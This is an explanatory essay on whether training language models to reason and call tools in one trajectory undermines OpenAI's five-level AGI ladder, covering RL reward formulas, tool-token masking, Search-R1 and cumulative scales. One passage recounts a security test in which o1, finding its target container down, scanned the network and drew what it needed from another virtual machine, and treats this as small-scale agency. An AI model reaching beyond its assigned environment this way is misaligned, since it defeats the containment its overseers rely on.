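# Does joint training of reasoning and tool use undermine AGI capability ladders?

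## The five-level ladder and models trained to reason with tools

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that could do most tasks at least as well as people can. Researchers disagree about when a system would qualify, and several organisations have drawn up ladders that rank progress towards AGI in successive levels. One of the best known comes from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. It places "reasoners", systems that solve problems, on the second level and "agents", systems that take actions, on the third. Since 2025, however, developers have trained many models to do both within a single attempt at a task. The model reasons, runs a search or a piece of code, receives the result and reasons further. This suggests that the two abilities grow together. The question is whether training models this way shows that the ladder misdescribes progress towards AGI.

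### OpenAI's five levels

OpenAI presented the scale to staff at a meeting in July 2024. The public first learned of it from Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Scale Ranks Progress Toward 'Human-Level' Problem Solving* (2024), a story by Rachel Metz with Shirin Ghaffary that TechCentral reprinted. Bloomberg also reproduced an OpenAI document with a one-line definition of each level, and Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* lists those definitions. The Bloomberg story describes some of the levels more fully than the document does.

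| Level | Name | Definition in the OpenAI document | Description in the news story |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbots | "AI with conversational language" | The kind of AI on sale in July 2024 |
| 2 | Reasoners | "human-level problem-solving" | Handles basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate-level education "who doesn't have access to any tools" |
| 3 | Agents | "systems that can take actions" | Can "spend several days taking actions on a user's behalf" |
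| 4 | Innovators | "AI that can aid in invention" | Comes up with innovations of its own |
| 5 | Organizations | "AI that can do the work of an organization" | The top of the scale |

OpenAI's executives told staff that the company was at level one and close to level two. They considered the scale unfinished and planned to collect feedback from employees, investors and the board. Later that month, the company wrote on X that it was "developing levels to help us and stakeholders categorize and track AI progress", as quoted by the 311 Institute.

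The difference between the two wordings matters a good deal for level three. A program that books one restaurant table meets the one-line definition because it takes an action, but it falls far short of several days of work. Level two is also ambiguous. Strictly, the phrase about tools applies only to the person, so the standard is what an educated human can do unaided. A fair comparison would presumably deny the AI its tools as well, though the wording doesn't require this. These reports include no test for either level, and Axios remarked that "human-level problem solving" could prove as hard to specify as AGI itself.

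Some ladders don't separate reasoning from acting. In *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, Goldman (2024) compared OpenAI's levels with an earlier scale from researchers at Google DeepMind, which runs from "emerging" through "competent", "expert" and "virtuoso" to "superhuman". The DeepMind levels rank how well a system performs at any task. OpenAI's levels rank kinds of ability, which leaves them open to an objection based on how developers now build models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has since said that level two enables level three, but the published definitions include no reason for the order.

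### How a language model learns to reason

A large language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run the model on vast amounts of text and adjust the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by over 100 experts. The resulting "base model" can continue almost any text but hasn't been trained specifically to solve problems.

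Post-training is further training that prepares the base model for use. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to imitate examples of good output. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts and is rewarded for the good ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes much of the progress since January 2025 to post-training and to extra computation during use, whereas earlier progress had come largely from bigger models and more pretraining.

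That extra computation goes mostly into chains of thought, which are text in which the model works through a problem before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without a chain of thought answered "sugar cube" and then forced the clues to fit. A reasoning model listed several candidates, including a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, checked them against the clues, and chose the coffee bean. The model generates a chain of thought token by token like any other text, and each written step becomes part of the input for the next. Chains of thought can also drift off the subject or become repetitive.

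Base models can produce chains of thought of a sort, but reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards made them much better. In this method, the model tries a task, a program checks the outcome, and training makes successful attempts more likely. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) credits OpenAI's 2024 model o1 with the first use of the method at scale. OpenAI did not publish most of the details, but the Chinese developer DeepSeek described its own version in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). That paper's experimental model, R1-Zero, is a clean example.

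DeepSeek's researchers started from a base model and skipped supervised fine-tuning. They used a template to prompt the model for a passage of reasoning followed by an answer. The reasoning could take any course. For each question the model produced 16 attempts, and a program rewarded those whose final answer was correct, with a further reward for keeping to the format. The training algorithm then calculated each attempt's "advantage" by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards were spread. Suppose that 4 of the 16 attempts are right and that, ignoring the format reward, a right answer receives a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training raises the probability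 of the tokens in the right attempts and lowers it for those in the wrong ones.

Under this scheme, the model learns nothing from a question it always or never solves, since every attempt earns the same reward. Developers therefore look for tasks of intermediate difficulty. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI and report that several wanted the model to succeed in at least 2 or 3 percent of its attempts before training began.

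R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions. Its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its chains of thought also grew longer, and it increasingly checked its own work and tried alternative approaches, though no human demonstration had taught it to. DeepSeek's finished model, R1, started instead with a cold start, a short round of supervised training on a few thousand example solutions. DeepSeek added this step mainly because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages.

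R1-Zero used no tools in any of this. DeepSeek checked its answers to programming problems with a compiler and test cases, but only after each attempt had ended, so the model had no error messages to respond to. R1-Zero thus shows that reinforcement learning can raise a model's score in competition mathematics fivefold without the model taking any action in the outside world. The AIME score does not show whether a model trained this way also becomes a better agent.

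### Tool calls, environments and trajectories

A language model produces only text, so it has to request a tool in text. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, give the example call("search", "Einstein"). Special markers before and after the request separate it from ordinary prose. Software around the model, often called scaffolding, detects the markers, halts the model, runs the search and pastes the result into the text. The model then continues with the result as part of its input. Other tools work the same way. A code interpreter runs a program and returns its output, and a browser tool clicks a button and returns the new state of the page. Zhang and colleagues distinguish tool calls, which either bring in new information or change something, such as a file, from ordinary text, which leaves the outside world unchanged.

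Training a model to use tools requires an environment, which Barber and Denain define as the set of actions open to the model together with the surroundings that determine what those actions do. A task adds an instruction and a grader, usually an automatic one. In one of their examples, the environment is a computer containing a software project's code, the task is to fix a bug, and the grader runs the project's tests. In another, the environment is a copy of the Airbnb website and the task is to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a given city on given dates. Most mathematics problems need only a question and a known answer, with no environment, because the model uses no tools on them.

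A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, including thoughts, tool calls, results and the final answer. In this short invented example, the question is how many days passed between the Wright brothers' first powered flight and Apollo 11's landing on the Moon.

| Step | Kind | Where the text comes from | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Thought | Model | I need two dates. The landing was on 20 July 1969. The flight was in December 1903, but I am not sure of the day. |
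| 2 | Search | Model | call("search", "date of Wright brothers first powered flight") |
| 3 | Result | Search engine | The first flight took place on 17 December 1903 near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina. |
| 4 | Thought | Model | Counting leap days over 65 years by hand invites mistakes. A short program is safer. |
| 5 | Code | Model | print((date(1969, 7, 20) - date(1903, 12, 17)).days) |
| 6 | Result | Code interpreter | 23957 |
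| 7 | Answer | Model | 23,957 days |

The model generates five of the seven steps, and outside programs supply steps 3 and 6. Researchers usually write such a record as a sequence of actions and observations. *UnifiedPlayers* (2026) writes a trajectory as (a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, a_T), where each action a is a tool call or the final answer and each observation o is what the tool returns. The example has three actions (the search, the program and the answer) and two observations. Alternating passages of reasoning with tool calls is called interleaved thinking.

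### Training with and without tools

A model without tools could be asked the same question, but it would have to recall the date of the flight from pretraining and count the leap days in its chain of thought. The grader would still check for 23,957. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) uses this arrangement for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the model generates a trajectory and a verifier gives one reward at the end. Tools change the steps the model takes between the question and its final answer.

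Zhang and colleagues formally treat the older kind of training as a decision problem with a single step, in which the model sees a prompt and gives one response. With tools, an episode runs over many steps. Each action can change the state of the environment, the outcome is uncertain, and the model sees only part of that state (a search engine returns a few passages, not the whole web). The developer can also reward progress as well as final success, although *Lean4AgenticRL* notes that developers typically reward only the final answer or the success of the task.

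A model in the second kind of training must also learn skills that reasoning alone doesn't require. It must search when its memory is unreliable, word the query so that it returns something useful, and change course if the result is irrelevant or the program crashes. But much of what the model does is the same in both kinds of training. In step 4 of the example, the model notes that a hand count is error-prone, which would be a sensible thought with or without an interpreter. The case for merging the two rungs rests on this overlap, while the case for keeping them apart rests on the skills that only tool use requires.

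Developers moved from the first kind of training towards the second within about a year. Barber and Denain recount that o1 learned from mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers, and that AI companies then widened the range of tasks, more recently to office work such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. Zhang and colleagues link researchers' growing interest in training with tools to OpenAI's 2025 model o3, which OpenAI says it trained to use tools through reinforcement learning. Models also learn tool use by imitation, through supervised fine-tuning. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said this method was growing especially for interleaved thinking and tool calls, because a developer can train on a single good trajectory, whereas reinforcement learning needs several attempts of differing quality.

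"Joint training" can mean several things. In the strictest sense, the model reasons and calls tools in the same trajectory, as in the table above. More loosely, a developer may mix pure reasoning problems and tool tasks in one training run, or train the abilities separately and combine them only in the final model. Good scores in both areas do not show which method the developer used.

### Tool use is only a part of agency

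Reasoning here means working through a problem in generated text before answering, and researchers measure it with tasks such as competition mathematics. Agency means pursuing a goal through a series of actions whose results the model sees and responds to. Researchers usually measure it with tasks such as repairing software. Tool use is narrower than agency and means calling outside programs such as a search engine or a code interpreter.

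Calling a calculator requires much less of a model than working alone for days. The invented trajectory contains two tool calls and would take a present-day model a few seconds. A week's delegated work requires a model to keep track of the goal through hundreds or thousands of steps, detect when a change it made on Monday has broken something by Wednesday, and determine when the job is done. A model that is excellent at single tool calls can still be poor at all of these.

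The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose evidence dates from before December 2025, lists ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, as examples of AI agents. It also reports that most experts thought AI could not independently carry out projects lasting several days. Such products therefore met OpenAI's one-line definition of an agent, but in most experts' view AI did not yet meet the fuller description. That judgement is now a year old, and models have advanced quickly since. OpenAI designed GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, to work directly inside other software, and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that it can lay out a circuit board or fill in a draft tax return.

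In the dispute about the ladder, the kind of agent task used in an experiment therefore matters as much as the result. If a model does better at mathematics when it can run code, that is evidence about tool use, and it bears only on the low end of level three. Long software repairs are closer to what OpenAI described in 2024, but even a repair that takes a model several hours falls short of acting on someone's behalf for several days.

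## What it would mean for reasoning and agency to be separate rungs

Someone who calls reasoning and agency separate rungs could be making any of five claims: that the two concepts differ, that systems reach the threshold for reasoning before the threshold for agency, that agency requires reasoning, that training one ability leaves the other unchanged, or that the two rest on different parts of the network. Evidence against one claim need not count against the rest, and joint training bears on some much more than on others.

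### Five claims and what would count against them

The weakest claim is that reasoning and agency are different concepts. It is true if a system could have either ability without the other. DeepSeek's R1-Zero solved competition problems without taking any action. A simple program that tries to book a table at a full restaurant every ten minutes until one comes free pursues a goal and responds to results without any written reasoning. The claim would fail only if every fair test of one ability also tested the other. No training method could show that, just as teaching children to read and write in the same lessons doesn't make reading and writing one skill.

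The claim that reasoning comes before agency needs a threshold for each ability. In its historical version, the first reasoner appeared before the first agent, so an earlier agent would refute it. The strict version covers every system, so a single clear case of an agent that falls short as a reasoner counts against it. Neither version includes a cause for the order. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, described a fairly mundane one in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*. OpenAI's o1-preview could not use tools, but o3, which came about six months later, could use them within its chain of thought. McGrew said OpenAI already wanted this when it was training o1, but it was difficult to implement, so reasoning without tools came out first at least partly because it was ready sooner.

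Dependence is a stronger claim than order because it means that a system cannot become a capable agent without being able to reason. A competent agent with poor reasoning would be evidence against it, as would a model that did equally well on long software repairs with and without a chain of thought. If agency does require reasoning, a model that starts with neither ability and trains only on agent tasks must either learn to reason during training or fail to become a capable agent.

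Joint training is not in itself evidence against the claim that training one ability leaves the other unchanged, though this is the claim it seems to challenge most. A school can teach French and algebra on the same day without either subject improving the other. To test the claim, researchers would need to train a model on only one ability and then test the other. Either a gain (transfer) or a loss (interference) would refute the claim.

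Finally, reasoning and agency might depend on different parts of the network. It would be evidence against this if disabling the components a model uses for mathematics also ruined its ability to repair software, or if training on either kind of task changed the weights in much the same way. Even if the two abilities shared components, reasoning could still come before agency, just as children walk before they run, though both use the same legs.

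Critics and defenders of the ladder could both cite the same result, because evidence against one of these claims can support another. Suppose that training a model only on mathematics makes it better at repairing software. That would refute the claim that training one ability leaves the other unchanged. It would also lend some support to the claim that agency depends on reasoning, since we would expect such an improvement if it did. The support is only partial, because one ability can help another without being necessary for it.

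### The test for a cumulative scale

Social scientists have a standard test for whether abilities form a ladder, which is to check whether they fit a cumulative scale, or Guttman scale. On such a scale, anyone who passes a harder item also passes every easier one. School arithmetic is a plausible example, since a pupil who can do long division can presumably also multiply and add. If the scale holds, you can tell from the number of items someone passed which ones they were, so a pupil who passes two of these three can add and multiply but not yet divide. The condition is demanding because five yes-or-no items allow 32 combinations of results, and only six of them fit the scale.

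With two abilities there are four possible profiles, and a ladder with reasoners below agents excludes one of them.

| | Below the agent threshold | At or above the agent threshold |
|---|---|---|
| **Below the reasoner threshold** | Neither: level 1 | Agent but not reasoner: excluded |
| **At or above the reasoner threshold** | Reasoner but not agent: level 2 | Both: level 3 |

A model that can reason but cannot act is consistent with the ladder, because level two describes such a model. However many of these models exist, they show only that reasoning can occur without agency, which the ladder allows. Models that can act but cannot reason (the top right-hand cell) would count against it, so released models of that kind matter a great deal to the argument.

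Scores are noisy, so one model that lands in the excluded cell by a point or two is only weak evidence against the ladder. Guttman's measure of fit, the coefficient of reproducibility, is one minus the share of pass/fail results that break the pattern. Suppose 12 of 20 models pass as reasoners and 8 pass as agents, and one of the agents is not a reasoner. Two tests of 20 models give 40 results, and one breaks the pattern, so the coefficient is 1 − 1/40, or 0.975.

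Two unrelated abilities would produce a coefficient almost as high. Forty percent of the 20 models fail as reasoners, and by chance 40 percent of those would pass as agents. That would put 3.2 models in the excluded cell and give a coefficient of 0.92. Comparing the one model actually in that cell with the 3.2 expected by chance is more informative than the coefficient.

### One ability can produce two rungs

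Reasoning and agency can be successive levels even if they grow together, as a small invented example shows. Suppose a single general ability underlies both and rises from 10 to 60 over six successive models. A model's reasoning score is its general ability plus 30. Its agent score is its general ability plus 10, because the agent test is harder. The threshold on both tests is 60.

For comparison, the table also includes a developer who works in separate stages, finishing with reasoning before starting on agency.

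| Model | Reasoning, one ability | Agency, one ability | Reasoning, separate stages | Agency, separate stages | Level in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 1 |
| B | 50 | 30 | 50 | 20 | 1 |
| C | 60 | 40 | 70 | 20 | 2 |
| D | 70 | 50 | 90 | 20 | 2 |
| E | 80 | 60 | 90 | 60 | 3 |
| F | 90 | 70 | 90 | 70 | 3 |

Reasoning and agency scores can rise together without refuting the order of the rungs. When one ability underlies both scores, each rises by ten points per model, and the two are perfectly correlated. The models still form a perfect ladder: two are at level one, two are reasoners only, two are both reasoners and agents, and none is an agent without being a reasoner. This holds whenever both scores depend on the same ability and the reasoning threshold requires less of it, because any model with enough ability to pass the agent threshold also has enough to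 pass the reasoning threshold.

It does count against treating the rungs as separate stages of development. Model D is at level two in both cases, but its agent score is 50 in one and 20 in the other. In the first case, the work that produced a reasoner also brought the model most of the way to being an agent, while in the second, the work of making it an agent had not begun. The levels record only passes and fails, so telling the two cases apart requires the underlying scores, which statistical studies of many models' benchmark results use.

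The example also shows that the classification depends heavily on the thresholds. If the agent threshold is lowered from 60 to 30, model B becomes an agent with a reasoning score of only 50, which puts it in the excluded cell even though the model hasn't changed. OpenAI's two descriptions of level three differ in roughly this way, since a single action satisfies one and the other requires several days of actions. A claim that reasoners come before agents has little content until someone sets both thresholds.

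Specialised training can also break the ladder. Suppose the developer trains model B on agent tasks, which adds 30 points to its agent score and nothing to its reasoning score. It now scores 60 as an agent and 50 as a reasoner. With the original thresholds, a model needs more than 20 points of agent-only gain to enter the excluded cell. So even if a common ability accounts for most of the progress, the order holds only while specialised gains stay smaller than the gap between the two tests.

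### Altman's claim that reasoners enable agents

Altman gave a reason for the order of the levels in September 2024, soon after OpenAI unveiled o1. Axios' *Altman previews big leaps ahead for OpenAI's Strawberry* reports that Altman said at a T-Mobile event that the move from level one to level two "took a while", and that the most exciting thing about level two was that "it enables level three relatively quickly". McKay's *Sam Altman says OpenAI's o1 Models Will Accelerate the Path to Level* paraphrases the same talk, describing level two as a springboard to agents.

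Altman is claiming that agency depends on reasoning, but how strongly is unclear. "Enables" could mean that nobody can build a level-three agent without a level-two reasoner, or only that a reasoner makes the agent much easier to build, which fits "relatively quickly" better. On either reading, training that improves both abilities together is consistent with his claim, because if reasoning helps an agent act well, developers have good reason to train it inside agent tasks. The claim would be in doubt if a strong agent relied little on reasoning, or if turning a strong reasoner into an agent took as much further work as turning any chatbot into one.

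One of OpenAI's security tests of o1, which Altman placed at the beginning of level two, fits the idea that reasoning and agency overlap. As Axios recounts, the model had to exploit a vulnerability in software running in a container, an isolated compartment on a computer. The container stopped running, so the model scanned the network and found the information it needed on a separate virtual machine. Changing course to reach a goal is agency on a small scale. The released o1-preview could not use tools, so the testers presumably supplied the connection to the computer. One episode is weak evidence of how often o1 could do this, and the task was far smaller than several days of work. But it is what one would expect if agency was already developing, though still below the threshold for its own level, as reasoning reached level two.

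In the Sequoia Capital interview, McGrew recalled that colleagues at OpenAI were working on a model that could operate a computer before several of them left to join Anthropic. OpenAI began developing reasoning in earnest in 2021, after they left, so work on one kind of agent started first. By McGrew's account, multimodality (the ability to handle images as well as text) then took many years to mature enough. Reasoning may also have been a bottleneck for this kind of agent, but it was not the only one, and a single line from reasoners to agents leaves out the others.

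### The case against any fixed order

One can also reject the order and treat the five levels as distinct applications of AI, or distinct outcomes, that could arrive in almost any sequence. Many people do long and varied jobs unsupervised but could not solve the problems expected of someone with a doctorate. Whole organisations run grocery shops, taxi fleets and factories without employing anyone who could. If people can be agents without reaching level two, and organisations can work without anyone at that level, it is hard to see why AI should have to reach level two before it can act as an agent or run an organisation.

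The higher levels raise the same difficulty. An AI might invent things when prompted before it could be trusted to work alone for days, or the reverse. An organisation of AI systems might keep a business running without inventing anything. Calling the five descriptions levels suggests that OpenAI knows what each requires and that each must follow the one before, but the company has published no argument for this.

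The human examples refute one version of the ladder by showing that neither the concept of an agent nor work in general requires doctorate-level problem solving. They are weaker evidence about language models, because a model trained on a vast amount of text may have to reason through things that a shop manager knows from decades of experience with objects, money and other people. Running a shop also takes some reasoning, such as working out why deliveries are late or which shifts are short of staff. Perhaps agents do need reasoning, but at a level well below the one OpenAI chose. In that case, the two abilities depend on each other much as Altman suggested, and OpenAI's mistake was setting the bar for level two too high.

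### DeepMind's levels and other ways to build a ladder

Google DeepMind's scale rates systems by performance and generality rather than by kind of ability, so it doesn't place reasoners before or after agents. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced the "Levels of AGI", defines performance as how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality as the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. A "competent" system matches at least the 50th percentile of adults who have the relevant skill, an "expert" one the 90th and an "exceptional" one (originally "virtuoso") the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone.

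A system can rate high on performance and low on generality, or the reverse. Morris and colleagues classed AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins, as superhuman but narrow. They classed the ChatGPT of September 2023 as general but only "emerging", the lowest level of AI on the scale, because it was competent at short essays and simple coding but not at most other tasks. A general system's rating is the minimum performance it achieves over most tasks, so the scale allows for uneven profiles, such as a model that excels at mathematics but fails at software repair.

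Autonomy has its own scale, from 0 to 5. At level 1, a person controls the task and uses the AI as a tool. The AI becomes a consultant at level 2, a collaborator at level 3, an expert that directs the work at level 4, and a fully autonomous agent at level 5. Morris and colleagues argue that progress in capability "unlocks" these arrangements without determining them, since a designer may decide to keep a very capable system under close human control. They expected the fully autonomous agent to become likely only with exceptional AGI or beyond. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses rival definitions of AGI, rates the framework highly for stating explicitly that its performance and generality ratings do not require autonomy.

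DeepMind uses "autonomy" to describe how a person and an AI share control, whereas agency here is a skill. Repairing software is a cognitive task, so it would count towards performance. DeepMind's separate scale for autonomy is therefore no evidence that reasoning and the skill of acting develop separately. The idea that capability unlocks autonomy means that how much freedom people can sensibly give a system depends on its overall capability. This is a claim of dependence rather like Altman's, although about different things.

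A ladder can also include both abilities on every rung. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) sorts tests into families such as reasoning, memory and tool use, and scores a system in each family by its worst result across that family's sets of tests. Every level has a separate threshold for each family, so strong reasoning can't make up for weak tool use. If a level required 60 points in both, model D in the invented example, with 70 for reasoning and 50 for agency, would not qualify. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the DeepMind levels, likewise starts from a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match. Such ladders can record growth in several abilities at once, but they no longer show a simple sequence in which one kind of AI follows another.

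### Ladders as thresholds of use

OpenAI's scale has a straightforward defence against the objection from joint training, which is that its levels mark thresholds of use, regardless of how developers produce the systems that cross them. A customer wants to know whether an AI can take over a job for several days, not whether the developer trained reasoning and tool use in the same trajectory or a year apart. Morris and colleagues defend their own levels in similar terms. Their first principle is to define AGI by capabilities, not processes, and they compare their scale to the levels of driving automation. Those levels help a driver know when to watch the road, however the engineers built the steering and brakes.

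Altman has described the scale's purpose in much the same way. Fortune (2024) had complained that the five levels never mention AGI, so readers cannot tell which of them would count as AGI. In a Bloomberg interview published in January 2025, quoted in PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*, Altman conceded that some people would call each of the levels AGI. Altman said the hope was for "some more specific grounding on where we are" rather than a yes-or-no verdict.

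If that is all the ladder is for, joint training cannot undermine it. Only the claim about order could still fail, and only if some agents are not reasoners. But a list of thresholds gives no grounds for predicting that a company at level two will soon reach level three, as Altman predicted in 2024. The defence also needs thresholds that outsiders can check, and OpenAI's published wording doesn't supply them. As the invented example showed, changing the threshold for agents can reverse the order without any change in the models.

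It is uncertain whether OpenAI still uses the scale. Altman still referred to "our five levels" in January 2025, but the company doesn't appear to have restated them in 2026 or announced that it was dropping them. Its president, Greg Brockman, described AGI more loosely at the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes him as calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", while welcoming listeners to "the AGI era".

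Almost three months later, Altman and Brockman returned to the idea of steps for a different purpose. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes their proposal that AI companies agree on limits to how smart their systems become, with safeguards in place before each step up. Such steps need a measurable threshold, but they don't require reasoning and agency to arrive one after the other.

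## How one reward trains thoughts and tool calls together

When a model reasons and calls tools in the same trajectory, a single reward at the end usually trains both. The algorithm applies the same rule to the words in a thought and a search query. This shared training is the main theoretical reason to doubt that reasoning and agency are separate rungs on a capability ladder, but it is much weaker evidence about the abilities themselves than about how they are trained.

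### The policy-gradient formula

Suppose a model makes several attempts at one task. The algorithm treats each trajectory as one sequence of tokens and estimates which change in the weights would raise the average reward fastest. Researchers call this direction of change the policy gradient. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, the estimate is essentially:

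∇J(θ) ≈ (1/G) Σᵢ (1/Nᵢ) Σₜ mᵢₜ · Aᵢ · ∇ log π(yᵢₜ | hᵢₜ)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | The model's weights |
| J(θ) | The reward the model can expect with those weights |
| ∇ | The gradient: how fast the quantity after it changes as each weight changes |
| G | The number of attempts in the group |
| Σᵢ, Σₜ | Sums over the attempts i and over the tokens t within an attempt |
| yᵢₜ | Token number t of attempt i |
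| hᵢₜ | Everything before that token: the task, the model's own text and any tool results |
| π | The probability that the model gives yᵢₜ after hᵢₜ |
| mᵢₜ | 1 if the model generated the token, 0 if a tool returned it |
| Nᵢ | The number of tokens the model generated in attempt i |
| Aᵢ | The advantage: the attempt's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation |

Versions used in practice also limit how far one update can shift a token's probability, and many penalize drift from the starting model. Both additions apply to thoughts and tool calls in the same way.

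The formula follows from writing the probability of a whole trajectory as the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model determines the probabilities of the tokens it writes, and the tool determines those of the results. The gradient of the expected reward is the average, over trajectories, of the reward times the gradient of the logarithm of the trajectory's probability. The logarithm turns the product into a sum with one term for each token. The terms for tool results are zero, because changing the model's weights does not change what a search engine returns for a given query. The remaining terms have the same form whether the token belongs to a thought or a tool call.

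In a survey of agentic reasoning, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) write the model's behaviour at each step as a product of two probabilities, π(z | h) × π(a | h, z), where z is the thought, a is the action and h is the history so far. The same weights θ produce both probabilities, so training changes how probable a thought is and also how probable each action is once the model has written that thought.

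### Four attempts at one question

Suppose the model makes four attempts at the earlier question about the number of days between the Wright brothers' first flight and the first Moon landing, and a program gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0.

| Attempt | Date of the flight | Counting the days | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches and finds 17 December | Runs a program | 23,957 | 1 | +1 |
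| 2 | Misremembers it as 14 December | Runs a program | 23,960 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | Searches and finds 17 December | Counts by hand and misses a leap day | 23,956 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | Remembers 17 December | Runs a program | 23,957 | 1 | +1 |

The average reward is 0.5. Every reward is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5 and the advantages are +1 and −1.

In attempt 1, the thought that a search is needed, the query, the program and the final answer all have a multiplier of +1, so the update makes them all more probable. The passage about Kitty Hawk that the search engine returned has a multiplier of 0. In attempt 3, every token the model wrote has a multiplier of −1, including a search query that may be identical to the one in attempt 1. The algorithm never computes separate scores for thinking and acting.

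### Leaving out what the tool returns

Setting m to 0 is called masking. Without it, the algorithm would treat the tool's text as though the model had chosen it, and make sentences from Wikipedia more or less probable depending on whether the final answer was right. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2025), who present a software framework for this kind of training in *VERLTOOL*, note that including the tool's tokens can make training unstable. In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 7 billion weights to use a search engine, with and without masking. The model's average score on seven sets of factual questions was 0.431 with masking and 0.343 without, where 1 would mean that every answer matched the reference answer.

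Masking applies only to text the model did not write. *R-Search* (2025) masks the retrieved documents but trains on the evidence the model extracts from them in its own words. Masked tool results remain in h, the text that precedes each later token, so the model is trained to respond well to search results without being trained to predict them.

### One step or many

Zhang and colleagues put their contrast between single-step and many-step training in the language of Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical description of a series of choices. Such a process has states, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to the next, rewards and a horizon T, which is the number of steps. In agent training, the model receives a partial observation oₜ of the state sₜ at each step t and takes an action aₜ. The goal is to maximise the expected value of

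R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … up to step T − 1,

where R is the reward for a step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

In single-answer training, T equals 1 and the sum reduces to R(s₀, a₀). Zhang and colleagues call this a "degenerate" decision process. On their account, a model that learns mathematics without tools is an agent that acts once and gets no response from its environment.

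But the number of steps depends on what counts as a step. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of how training assigns credit, Chenchen Zhang (2026) treats each token of a chain of thought as an action, which makes reasoning a decision process with thousands of steps. Reasoning still differs from agent training in where the next state comes from. In pure reasoning, the next state is the text so far plus the token the model has just written. In agent training, it also depends on something outside the model, such as a web page or a test suite, and parts of the state may be hidden.

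Either way, reasoning-only training is a limiting case of agent training. That is about as consistent with keeping the two rungs separate as with merging them. Walking on flat ground is a limiting case of mountaineering, yet we would still expect people to manage flat ground first. A shared formula doesn't show how much more learning the general case requires. The formalism is also broad enough to cover a thermostat or a game of chess, so fitting it implies very little about whether two tasks share skills.

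### From ReAct to Search-R1

Interleaving thoughts with actions is older than this kind of training. Researchers usually trace it to ReAct, a method that Yao and colleagues introduced in 2022, which left the model's weights unchanged. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, ReAct put a few worked examples in the prompt so that the model would cycle through thought, action and observation. The thoughts let the model make and revise plans, while the actions brought in information from sources such as the web.

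This makes the order of the levels awkward, because a ReAct system that looked something up already met OpenAI's one-line definition of an agent two years before OpenAI released a reasoner. The system still fell far short of OpenAI's fuller description of an agent.

Prompting could elicit the pattern but couldn't improve it through practice. Later developers trained models on example tool calls, which, Zhang and colleagues argue, mostly taught them to copy fixed patterns and left them poor at recovering from errors. Reinforcement learning removed the need for a demonstration of every good move. Search-R1 is a simple complete case:

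1. A template asks the model to reason, to search whenever it lacks some knowledge, and to mark its final answer.
2. Each query returns three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia.
3. If the model stops without a query or an answer, the software adds a note that the action was incorrect, and the model tries again.
4. The attempt ends with an answer or at a limit on the number of actions. A program gives a reward of 1 if the answer exactly matches the known one, and otherwise 0.
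5. The algorithm computes the advantages and updates the weights, using only tokens the model generated.

The model searched more often as training went on, even though no part of the reward was for searching. Its responses became shorter over the first 100 steps, as it dropped filler, then grew longer as it retrieved more passages. The 7-billion-weight model averaged 0.431, compared with 0.276 for the same model after similar training without search and 0.304 for a model that received passages once, before answering.

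Jin and colleagues got their best result with an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). GRPO averaged only 0.350 from the same starting model. PPO trains a second network to estimate the expected reward at each point in an attempt, so two tokens in the same attempt can have different advantages. Those estimates still come from the one reward at the end.

*ReTool* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used PPO in much the same way, but with a code interpreter instead of a search engine. The model first trained on solutions in which code had replaced hand calculation. During reinforcement learning, it received +1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one, and the interpreter returned error messages as well as results. After 400 training steps, a model with 32 billion parameters scored 67.0% on the 2024 AIME, while a version trained on text alone scored 40.0% after 1,080 steps.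 The tool-trained model also began to correct its own faulty code, though the reward did not depend on whether the code ran.

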